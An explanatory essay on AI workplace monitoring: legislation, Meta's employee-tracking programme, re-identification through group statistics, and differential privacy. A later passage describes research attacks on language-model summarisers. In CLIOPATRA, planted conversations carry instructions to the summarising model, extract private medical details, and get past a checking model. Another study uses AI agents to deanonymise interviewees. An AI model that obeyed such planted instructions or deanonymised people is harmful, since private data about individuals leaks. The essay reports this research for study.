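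Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even "the most innocuous tools". The new bill dropped the notices before use and the restrictions on customer ratings. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, saying it would burden small firms, regulate low-risk software and discourage tools that could reduce bias in human decisions. The point about bias deserves attention because a manager's unaided judgement gets no comparable review. Supporters replied that employers could keep their systems and would only need a person to check the most serious decisions. They also cited a survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions about staff, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. Those figures warrant caution because the survey came from ResumeBuilder, a company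 that sells help with job applications.

Unlike AB 1883, SB 947 lets a union and an employer waive it in a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so explicitly, sets out pay and conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". Unions can trade the waiver for rules that suit their own workplace. But a member who preferred the statutory rights loses them, which makes the dissenter's problem worse than in Germany.

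The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties, but they start later. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Software that only evaluates employees is therefore covered, even if nobody proposes to dismiss them. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality and document the systems' accuracy. Employers must put trained people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives before they start using it.

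These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 after companies complained that the technical standards they needed for compliance weren't ready. A fair objection to the delay is that employers were already buying the systems. Systems on the market by the new date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an employer that buys a scoring system in 2027 may be able to use it for years without the duties applying.

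## How can employees keep control once monitoring is in use?

A works council negotiates before the software is introduced, and SB 947 applies once an employer wants to discipline or dismiss somebody. Neither helps Marta much when the notetaker is already running and she wants it to stop for five minutes. For that she needs agency, meaning the practical power to see, limit, stop and contest monitoring without penalty. Many privacy settings don't provide this. Marta can't use a switch she can't find, and she has reason to fear a penalty if using one alerts her manager.

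### What each control needs in order to work

If only Marta can see her talk time, she has little else to contest. But a company policy against looking isn't enough, because an administrator may be able to change the permissions and a lawyer may be able to demand the records in a dispute. The figure is safest if it never leaves her laptop. Measuring her talk time takes only her own microphone and a clock, but to count how often she interrupts people, the software has to hear them too. The employer also usually owns the laptop and may have installed other software that takes screenshots, which could show the figure.

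Marta might want minutes of the meeting, and perhaps private coaching, but object to any analysis of her voice. She needs a separate choice for each combination of signal and purpose. Four signals (her words, talk time, tone and calendar) and three purposes (minutes, coaching and appraisal) make twelve choices, and she would probably stop reading them partway through and leave most at the default. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, showed how much defaults matter at work. At one American company, far more new employees saved for a pension when the company enrolled them automatically, although they were free to leave. Sensitive analysis should therefore start only after a person opts in. Marta's choices must cover what the software infers as well as what it records. Otherwise, she could turn off tone analysis and the software could still rate her mood from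 the transcript.

A pause button has to stop the recording itself immediately, without leaving a log that the employee's manager can read. In chat, as in meetings, it doesn't help when someone unexpectedly shares something private, such as a colleague telling an employee that he is getting divorced. A command to erase the last ten minutes would cover more of these cases.

When an employee withdraws consent to monitoring, the employer should also delete the data it has already collected about them. This is difficult because by then the company may have a recording, a transcript, several scores, a backup and a summary that somebody pasted into an email. The vendor may have copies too. The employer can delete all of these only if it knows where they are, and it should tell the employee about anything the law requires it to keep.

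If the company has also trained a model on Marta's messages, deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data, but that takes a lot of computing. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that needs less. The company splits the training data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If all of Marta's data is in one part, the company has to retrain only one of the 20 models. But it must split the data this way before training, and it must know which data is hers.

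Other methods adjust a trained model so that it appears to have forgotten something. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested some of these in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models that had to stay useful for other tasks retained on average 21 per cent of what they were supposed to forget, and 83 per cent after the researchers compressed them, as companies routinely do to save memory. Newer methods may do better, but employees have no way to check.

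Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. An employer could avoid most of the need to delete models by waiting a month before training on new data, so that people have time to withdraw while their data is still easy to delete.

Employees can point to the recording to correct a misspelt name in a transcript. If the software calls an employee disengaged, the best evidence against it is probably the employee's own account, which the employer may consider self-serving. European law helps a little. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so employees can probably demand to see inferences about them as well. Getting an inference changed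 is harder than correcting a factual error. A workable system would let employees delete an inference or attach an explanation, and would update every summary and average that used it.

Employees who can correct the AI's inferences about them would mostly correct the unflattering ones, so the remaining record would be too favorable. This does no harm in private coaching. It would be a serious flaw in an appraisal, but that seems a better reason to keep such inferences out of appraisals than to stop employees from correcting them.

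Human review, which SB 947 will require for some dismissals, works only if the reviewer has enough time, evidence other than the score, and the authority to overturn the result. An employer could publish how often its reviewers disagree with the software. If they have upheld all of the last 500 scores, either the software is extremely accurate or the reviewers aren't really checking it. Approving scores without checking them may not satisfy European law either. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply when a manager approves whatever the software recommends.

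### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented dispute over such controls took place at Meta, where many of the monitored workers build software. In April 2026 the company told its American staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which would record keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks on their work computers and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Many employees later petitioned against it. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the programme covered contingent workers as well as full-time employees, and that a pop-up would ask them to enable it. MCI's approved applications included Gmail, Google Chat, the programming tool VS Code and Metamate, the in-house assistant that later featured in the layoff lawsuit.

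Meta wanted the data to train AI agents that can use a computer on their own. Its models were good at coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), Meta told staff they could help simply by doing their daily work, and promised not to use the data for anything else. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later argued that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average cleverer than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

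If Meta kept its promise, MCI was monitoring but not surveillance, which counts in its favour. But employees could not verify the promise, and at first they could not refuse. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Employees therefore had no real choice when the pop-up appeared. When they worried about health and financial information in Gmail, Bosworth suggested they avoid checking personal email at work.

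On 12 May Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several of the company's American offices. The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and directed readers to a petition. They also cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects American workers who organise for better conditions, as Paul (2026) reported in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. Layoffs were about a week away, so objecting alone was risky, and the petition let employees object together. It had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800.

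By then employees knew more about the monitoring they objected to. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a list of more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees working from home said MCI had used up their monthly internet allowance within days. One employee used an AI model to analyse the log files and concluded that the tool also had access to web addresses, code changes and anything people copied and pasted, and that it stored this information unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

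MCI also captured emails and chats that employees abroad sent to U.S. colleagues who had the tool. Meta notified the employees abroad, but they couldn't turn off the tool on a colleague's laptop. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that putting such chats into an AI model is incompatible with the purpose for which people wrote them. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data fell outside the tool's "primary purpose", but that doesn't cover what happens to the data once Meta has it.

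In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced two concessions. The first let employees pause MCI for up to 30 minutes at a time. This helped with tasks like booking a doctor's appointment, but someone who wanted to stay unrecorded for an eight-hour day would have had to pause it sixteen times. Pausing also did not affect data that Meta already held.

The second concession let employees request a full exemption. Remote workers with limited bandwidth were among those who could apply, according to DIGIT. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. An exemption stops the monitoring, so it is worth more than a pause to anyone who gets one. But employees have to identify themselves to the employer as objecting in order to request it. Neither change let people choose between signals, for example by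 allowing clicks and refusing screenshots.

One of Meta's safeguards also made control harder. The company said it would "dissociate" the data from information that identified employees, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. That would hinder a manager who wanted to search for Jonas, but it would also stop Jonas from seeing, correcting or withdrawing his own data. If Meta can't tell whose data is whose, it also can't retrain a model without one person's contribution. Private conversations would still contain any names that people mentioned in them.

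On 18 June Meta discovered that anyone inside the company could open data from its employee-tracking programme. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Kasriel said staff had dealt with the problem within four hours, but that the first fix didn't hold. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes a security notice about employee data across 45,000 database tables, including "private conversations, people and performance data". The incident rated a 2 on Meta's scale, which runs from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to Quartz (2026).

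Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme while it investigated. An employee's security report led to the pause. The petition had warned of the same risk but hadn't stopped MCI. Bosworth acknowledged to staff that the implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review.

In an interview filmed later that month, Bosworth said that a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place, and that no outsider had broken in. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that he also described the June concession as an "infinite pause" that people could use whenever they liked. This doesn't fit the half-hour limit in Kasriel's announcement, unless Bosworth meant that people could keep renewing the pause.

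Bosworth gave another reason for widening the opt-outs, which is more damaging to Meta's original position. He said MCI had been collecting too much similar data, and that a model learns more from variety. If so, Meta probably never needed data from nearly all of its American staff. A smaller group of volunteers with different jobs might have served it better, and Meta could have asked for them in April.

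The suspension stopped new collection but didn't settle what Meta would do with the data it already had. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that MCI was suspended, not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it came back. Kasriel had said Meta would restart MCI only once confident in its data protection. Meta hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it. Until it does, employees can't know whether deleting the files would be enough.

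### When refusing gives people away

Optional participation would be the most valuable of Meta's concessions, but it might not be enough if managers can see who declines. The legal scholar Scott Peppet explained why in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), applying economists' argument about sellers who know more than their customers. Once people can easily prove something good about themselves, those with the most to gain will do so, and everyone else has to worry about what others will infer from their silence.

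In a hypothetical team of ten, private coaching scores run from 1 to 10, with one employee at each score. Each employee can show the manager their score or stay silent. The manager assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of the silent group, so employees disclose their score whenever it is higher than that average.

| Round | Silent at the start | Manager's assumption | Who discloses |
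|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At first, the employee with a score of 5 benefits from staying silent, because the manager assumes a score of 5.5. Once five colleagues have disclosed their scores, the manager assumes that anyone still silent has a 3. By the end, only the lowest scorer is silent, and the manager knows that score too. Nobody was ordered to disclose, and all ten employees had a formal right to refuse throughout.

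Privacy is unlikely to unravel so completely in real offices. Complete unravelling requires scores that people can't fake, a manager who knows that everyone has one, and disclosure that has no drawback for the employee. If each employee thought privacy was worth one point on the scale, the three lowest scorers would stay silent. Managers may also be less suspicious than the one in the example. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't sceptical enough about information that others withheld. Partial unravelling is still bad for someone like Tomas, who is on probation and can't risk being taken for a 3.

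Hiding who opted out makes silence harder to interpret. The example can be extended with ten more employees who never turned the coaching on but would have had the same spread of scores. The manager can't tell them from the first ten. All twenty start out silent, with an average of 5.5, and the employees with scores from 6 to 10 disclose as before. The remaining fifteen average 4.67, because the ten without scores would still have averaged 5.5. The employee with a 5 then discloses, which lowers the average to 4.64. The process stops there because those with scores from 1 to 4 are better off silent.

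So secrecy protects some employees but disadvantages others. An employee who never used the tool, but would have scored 9, looks like someone who scored 4.64 and has no score to show otherwise. Some employees will turn on the coaching just to get a score. The protection disappears if the manager sees a list of active users or if employees have to apply to the manager for an exemption.

A ban on disclosing scores to managers works better. If the manager can't see any scores, she can't infer anything from an employee's silence, and she keeps assuming a 5.5 for everybody. The rule has to stop managers from asking for scores and from using any they receive, since employees can still send screenshots. Designers can help by leaving out certificates and buttons for sharing results. The employee with a 10 can fairly complain that the rule takes away a chance to get credit for real skill. But she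 can still show the manager her work, which is usually better evidence than a coaching score.

### Feedback for the people in the meeting

Researchers have built tools that give feedback to participants themselves. Samiha Samrose, Daniel McDuff and colleagues describe an early one in *MeetingCoach* (2021). They first surveyed 120 people about which signals would be useful; answers included turn-taking and sentiment. They then showed a dashboard mock-up to 16 people, recorded the video meetings of eight teams over four weeks, and produced a personal dashboard for each participant.

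In interviews and surveys with 23 people, the researchers found that reviewing the dashboard made participants more aware of how their meetings had gone. This is a modest result, since people can become aware that they dominate a meeting and keep doing it. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the meetings improved. Private feedback has limits too, because the researchers had to record everyone to produce each person's individual dashboard.

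In later Microsoft research, *Are We On Track?* (2025), Xinyue Chen, Lev Tankelevitch and colleagues tested two AI prototypes designed to help meetings stay on purpose through goal reflection. Fifteen knowledge workers tried them with data from their own meetings. The passive prototype gave feedback that people could glance at or ignore, while the active one intervened to make them reflect on whether the discussion still served its goals.

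Participants found that the passive version helped them stay focused. The active version was better at prompting them to act immediately, but it risked interrupting the conversation. Both versions depended on clear goals, because nobody can judge whether a meeting is off track without knowing what it is meant to achieve. The researchers recommend letting users control when and how strongly the AI intervenes. The study had only 15 participants, so it is better suited to identifying these trade-offs than to measuring how much either version helps.

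This approach is attractive for privacy because it evaluates the discussion without needing to guess anybody's mood. But the discussion isn't perfectly separate from the people in it. If a warning appears while Jonas is talking, everyone can see whose remarks set it off. A control that any participant can use also raises the question of who decides for the group. Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a tension between giving everybody a say and getting through the meeting.

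Workers' privacy concerns about such tools go beyond being recorded. For *Algorithmic Power or Punishment* (2023), Vedant Das Swain and colleagues interviewed 28 information workers about AI that infers performance and wellbeing from passively collected data. The workers' acceptance depended on how the AI could affect their jobs, whether it intruded on life outside work, and whether it left them flexibility in how they worked. They could accept sharing inferences with selected people if they could negotiate those inferences first. Negotiating would let Marta explain that she had a cold before anyone else read that she was disengaged. But if she can also choose which inferences to share, her manager will soon wonder about the ones she withholds.

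## Can team statistics be published without exposing individuals?

If the software reported only on whole teams, Marta's manager would have no withheld scores to wonder about. An aggregate report gives a statistic about a group without naming anyone in it, such as a team's average hours of evening and weekend work. But managers already know a lot about their teams, and they can often work out one person's figure by subtracting what they know about the others from the team's total. Microsoft nonetheless promises, on its product page for Viva, a suite of workplace analytics and survey tools, that individuals "can never be identified" from the figures managers see.

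### Data without names

If an employer deletes the names from its data but gives analysts everything else, with one row per person, individuals can still be identifiable. Cynthia Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes two well-known cases. Medical records from a Massachusetts insurance commission had no names but still gave each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. A researcher matched these with the voter register and found the state governor's records. The internet company AOL replaced its users' names with random strings before releasing their search histories, but a *New York Times* reporter traced one history to a resident of Georgia.

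Identifying people in an office is easier, because colleagues know so much about each other. If a row in the data describes an engineer in Leeds with eleven years' service who had no meetings in the last two weeks of August, anyone who remembers who was on holiday can work out who it is.

Microsoft's Viva Insights, which computes statistics from email, calendars, calls and chats, gives analysts rows of data about individual employees without their names. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, an employer can allow employees to remove their behavioural data from these rows. That opt-out doesn't apply to group figures, so the hours of an employee who opts out would still count towards the team's average.

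### How a minimum group size works

The usual protection for group statistics is to withhold them for groups below a minimum size. Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* describes two such minimums in Viva Insights. The minimum team size determines which managers can see team figures at all. The minimum group size hides the figures for any week in which too few people were active in Outlook and Teams. An administrator can raise either number but can't set it below five.

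In November 2021 the minimum team size was higher, at ten, according to jillybean (2021), a Microsoft employee answering questions on the company's forum. Microsoft's *Privacy considerations for Viva Insights* says the default for group size was five in an older version of the product. Other companies use similar numbers. Qualtrics' *Confidentiality Overview (EX)* gives a default of five responses for its employee surveys, and Gallup's *Are there times when I won’t receive a report* gives four.

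A minimum team size of five protects people less than it seems to, because Microsoft counts the manager as part of the team. Suppose a manager and her four staff average 6 hours of after-hours work a week, or 30 hours in total. She knows she worked 10 of those hours, so her staff worked the other 20, which gives her the average for a group of four, 5 hours each, that the software would not have shown her.

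### Subtracting one average from another

Differencing means finding one person's value by comparing statistics for two groups that differ only by that person. Suppose a team of ten averages 6 hours of after-hours work a week. One person leaves, and the other nine average 5. The ten worked 60 hours in total and the nine worked 45, so the person who left worked 15. A minimum group size of five would not prevent this, because both groups are well above it.

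The answer is exact if the two averages cover the same week, as when the manager runs the same report before and after someone updates the staff list. If they cover different weeks, the answer is only an estimate, because the other nine people's hours may have changed too.

A higher minimum group size doesn't solve the problem, because the same subtraction works on groups of 500 and 499. Rounding helps large groups much more than small ones. If the software rounds averages to one decimal place, the manager of the ten can still tell that the leaver worked between about 14 and 16 hours. With 500 people, the same rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 50 hours either way, which hides the leaver's hours.

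Some products also hide figures that could be used to work out a hidden score by subtraction. Viva Glint, Microsoft's survey tool, doesn't show the score of a department with only one respondent, but anyone who knew the company's overall score and every other department's could calculate it. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* explains that the software therefore also hides the next smallest department's score, so that the hidden departments have at least two respondents between them.

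The default minimum of two is low. If two departments have one respondent each, together they meet this minimum, so the software hides nothing else. Subtraction then gives the sum of the two people's scores, and either person could subtract their own to find the other's. The software also shows any department with 400 or more respondents, even if this would allow someone to calculate a hidden score. This exception is reasonable if the software rounds the scores, because rounding protects them as it does in the company of 500.

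Qualtrics offers similar protection for teams within teams. If a manager's unit has seven responses and a team inside it has five, the software can hide the smaller team because only two responses come from outside it. An administrator has to turn on this "enhanced" level of confidentiality, whereas the basic minimum of five responses is on by default.

None of these checks can account for everything a manager knows, such as last month's figures in an old slide deck. Dwork explains that it is computationally infeasible in general to compare each new request with all the earlier ones and refuse those that would expose someone, and that a refusal can itself reveal information.

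### Uniform groups and narrow filters

A single figure can sometimes reveal everyone's answer. If six people rate their trust in management from 1 to 5 and the average is 1, the manager can tell that all six gave a 1, even if the answers were anonymous. The same happens when a report says that nobody on a team would recommend the company as an employer. A larger minimum group size makes complete agreement less likely, but exposes more people when it occurs. One partial remedy is to report extreme results only as a range, such as "below 2".

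Filters cause a different problem by letting a manager build groups the company never meant to report on. Suppose a company of 500 has eight roles, five sites and five bands for length of service. That makes 200 combinations, averaging 2.5 people each. A filter for engineers might select 60 people, and adding a filter for Leeds might reduce them to 12. If only one of the twelve has more than ten years' service, the software will not show that person's hours. But it may show the averages for all twelve and for the other eleven, and the manager can work out the missing person's hours by multiplying each average by its group size and subtracting.

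Both survey products have defences against this, though they aren't always on. Qualtrics can merge a small subgroup with the next smallest one if an administrator has marked the relevant field as sensitive. In Viva Glint, an administrator has to enable the setting that stops people from isolating hidden groups with filters. When someone filters by how people answered another question, Glint does enforce a higher minimum of ten responses for scores and twenty for comments.

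### Differential privacy

All these rules require the publisher to anticipate what information a reader might combine. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data, whatever else the reader knows. The usual way to meet this limit is to add random noise.

Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a company's records that differ only in one person's record. K is the procedure that turns records into a published report, and S is any set of possible reports. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S:

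Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the data has no effect, so the report is perfectly private but contains no information about the team. At ε = 1, one person's data can multiply or divide a probability by at most 2.72. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the report will put the team's average above 8 hours, changing Jonas's hours to any number could only move that chance to between 3.7 and 27 per cent. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is almost no limit. Dwork describes the choice of ε as a social question and tends to think of values from 0.01 to about 1.1.

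Random noise can protect individuals in a survey without ruining the overall result. Suppose each employee privately flips a coin before answering "Are you looking for another job?" If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. Someone who is looking says yes three quarters of the time, and someone who isn't says yes a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 40 of 100 employees say yes, the best estimate is that 30 are looking, because 30 job seekers and 70 others would produce 40 yeses on average. Nobody can be sure from an employee's answer whether that person is looking.

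That estimate has a typical error of about 9 people. If employees instead gave their true answers to someone who added noise only to the total, the typical error at the same ε would be only about 1.3, but they would have to trust whoever collected the raw answers.

Differential privacy limits only what an employee's own record adds to a team report. Even when it is used perfectly, a manager can still learn about her from what her colleagues' data suggests. In Dwork's example, someone who already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a database that gives that average, although he isn't in the database.

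### The team of ten with noise added

To protect the person who left the team of ten, the company first needs to know how much one person could change the average, so it counts at most 20 hours per person. Everyone knows who is on the team, so the aim is to hide only each person's hours. If one person's hours changed from 0 to 20, the average of ten people would change by 20 ÷ 10 = 2 hours, which is called the sensitivity of the average.

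The company then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes small errors more likely than large ones. The scale b, equal to the sensitivity divided by ε, determines the spread of the noise, and the standard deviation is b times the square root of 2. At ε = 1, b is 2 hours and the standard deviation is about 2.8 hours.

Subtraction no longer reveals the leaver's hours. The manager would multiply the first noisy average by ten, multiply the second by nine, and subtract. This also multiplies the noise, so her estimate would have a standard deviation of 40 hours, although the true answer must be between 0 and 20. But the average is no longer much use either. It would be wrong by over 2 hours in 37 per cent of reports, so a team that averages 6 hours could easily appear to average 3 or 9.

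The same calculation gives much better results for larger groups, because each person has less effect on the average:

| People in the group | Most that one person can change the average | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 | Standard deviation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 50 | 0.4 hours | 0.57 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 100 | 0.2 hours | 0.28 hours | 2.8 hours |
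| 500 | 0.04 hours | 0.06 hours | 0.57 hours |

For 500 people, the noise at ε = 1 is about three and a half minutes, which no manager would notice.

### A report every week

Many dashboards update weekly, and the privacy loss accumulates with each update. Under basic composition, the ε values of successive releases add up, so fifty-two weekly reports at ε = 1 have a total ε of 52. The corresponding factor, e^52, has 23 digits, so the guarantee for the full year provides no meaningful protection.

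This total applies to a person's pattern of work over the year. Any single week's hours appear in only one report and are still protected at ε = 1. But managers are usually more interested in habits, and random errors tend to cancel out over many reports. If the manager could do the subtraction every week for a year, the error in her estimate of one colleague's usual hours would fall from 40 hours to about 5.5.

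More careful accounting can reduce the total ε if the company accepts a tiny probability, called δ, that the limit fails. With δ at one in 100,000, a common method called Rényi accounting reduces the total for 52 reports at ε = 1 from 52 to about 42. The reduction is proportionally larger when each report has a smaller ε. For 52 reports at ε = 0.1, the total falls from 5.2 to about 3.2.

The company could instead fix the total privacy loss allowed for the year and divide it among the reports. With a yearly total of 1 and basic composition, an average for 500 people would have noise of about 2.9 hours if published weekly, but only 14 minutes if published quarterly. For the team of ten, even quarterly reports would have noise of 11 hours. A large company can therefore publish useful company-wide figures a few times a year with little loss of privacy, but a weekly figure for a small team can't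 be both accurate and private in this sense.

Managers mostly want figures for small teams. On Microsoft's forum, someone asked what the product could offer a customer who was keen to buy it but whose teams mostly had fewer than nine people. Such requests give vendors a commercial reason to lower their minimums. In 2024, Microsoft lowered the minimum for user-level figures on its AI assistant usage dashboard and let administrators configure that minimum (Microsoft, 2024).

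Small groups also get less reliable statistics when a company adds the same noise to everyone's figures. A presentation on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the American standards agency NIST, listed this as a hazard because noise that barely affects a large group's results can distort a small group's. If a company compares the workload of its 400 office staff with that of its 12 night workers, the night workers' figure will be less reliable.

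NIST finalised the guidelines in March 2025, partly to help organisations judge vendors' claims that nobody can be re-identified. Microsoft's "never" is one claim that needs this scrutiny. Its documentation for an older version of Viva Insights said that it applied differential privacy to managers' figures by "introducing slight variations to the data", but gave no value for ε. Slight variations in a ten-person average imply a large ε, unless one person can barely affect the figure. The strength of differential privacy's guarantee depends on ε, so a vendor that doesn't state the value has promised little.

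### Comments and summaries

Text is harder to protect than averages because one unusual detail can identify its author. Viva Glint shows comments word for word once a group has ten survey respondents, even if some of them didn't write a comment. A manager whose team has 13 respondents may therefore read comments from only four of them. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* includes a notice telling employees to "take care not to identify yourself in the comments". An employee who wants to complain about 6 a.m. calls with a supplier in Osaka can't follow that advice if she is the only person who takes them.

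A summary written by a language model removes her spelling and favourite phrases, but it may still mention Osaka. It may also quote her. To measure this risk, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software then sorted the conversations by topic and described each group using representative examples. Planted text appeared word for word in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

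Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like contact details or the planted phrases. The leaks stopped, but 22 of the 54 groups disappeared from the results. The test was fairly easy for the deletion software, which had patterns for the kinds of text it needed to find. As Mehta acknowledges, the software would miss a description of someone as a developer from Palo Alto who posted about a startup on a certain date. A group of 25 conversations may also come from far fewer than 25 people.

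Language models have made such descriptions much easier to trace. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an AI agent with web search look for it. The agent identified the publication in six of the 24, at less than 50 cents and about four minutes per interview. Some were dissertations, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and that the deletions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

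Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work. But in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News from what they had written. An employer could do something similar without the public internet, because its project plans, calendars and support tickets show who worked on what.

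These studies used people's full interviews or posts, and a short summary of a whole group contains far less detail. The most thorough attack on group summaries targets Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. In Clio, one model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A second model describes each remaining group, and a third checks that the descriptions protect privacy.

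In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy and added artificial medical conversations to 1,000 real chats. Their attacker knew one person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn that person's disease. The attacker submitted fake conversations that resembled the target's and contained instructions for the model writing the description. The fakes also helped the group reach its minimum size, because the system counted conversations without checking that they came from different real people.

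When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker learned the disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for a model that guessed from the known details alone. The figure was 81 per cent with another family of models. Larger datasets gave better protection. In a set of 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident could learn the disease of 2 per cent of targets on the Claude version, though every guess was right. The checking model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

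Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack was. It later reported that outside testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers hadn't considered an attacker who plants conversations. Planting text would be easy in a workplace, where anyone in a chat channel can post messages, although the company would know who wrote them. The more ordinary risk at work is probably that a manager recognises Osaka in a summary nobody has tampered with.

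### Private summaries

Differential privacy can protect text too, if the model writing the summary never sees the original messages. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Google, describes such a system. It groups similar conversations using a method that adds random noise, and skips groups that are too small by a noisy count. For each sampled conversation, a language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone. The word "Osaka" can't appear unless it is on the list, and one person's use of it would have little effect on the count.

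Privacy protection makes less common topics disappear from the summaries. With weak protection (a total ε of about 17, adding up the parts), the summaries covered 72 per cent of the topics that an ordinary system found. With stronger protection (a total ε of about 5), they covered only 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A model used as a judge rated the private summaries higher in most comparisons, perhaps because they were more focused, but it gave both kinds very low marks when it scored them separately. An employer might never learn from these summaries about an unusual problem, such as harassment on one shift.

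Liu and colleagues' guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so an employee who complains about the same thing in forty chats has much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of this system, the attack's confident guesses were right 15 to 51 per cent of the time at ε = 25 and 58 to 100 per cent at ε = 50, compared with every time on Clio. Annamalai and colleagues consider both ε values too high for adequate protection in the worst case.

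Another option is to publish only counts instead of written summaries. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google does this for Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. A language model sorts transcripts from users who have agreed to share them into categories such as reminders and business meetings. The model runs inside sealed hardware designed to keep the transcripts from Google's own staff. The system releases only noisy counts, with differential privacy at ε = 1 for each user rather than each recording.

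The model could also answer questions like "is the user frustrated?" Because the noise is added to the counts, a badly worded question can't expose one person's answer. But the questions have to be chosen in advance, and the arithmetic for small teams is the same as before. If each employee adds at most 1 to a single count, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. In a company of 500, that hardly matters. In a team of ten where three people are frustrated, the published number would be off by two or more about one time in seven.

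## Does reporting only on groups end the surveillance of individuals?

Even if a company's published statistics expose nobody, the company had to collect data about each employee to calculate them. Employees may reasonably ask what else could happen to that data.

In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, distinguishes listening to employees from monitoring them. Employers that listen tell staff what they collect and look only at combined results, whereas monitoring is often done secretly and used to punish people for what it finds. His example of listening is a company that holds a quarterly webinar and announces that it will extract common themes from the questions and the chat, without anyone reporting that "Tyler said this, Ben said that."

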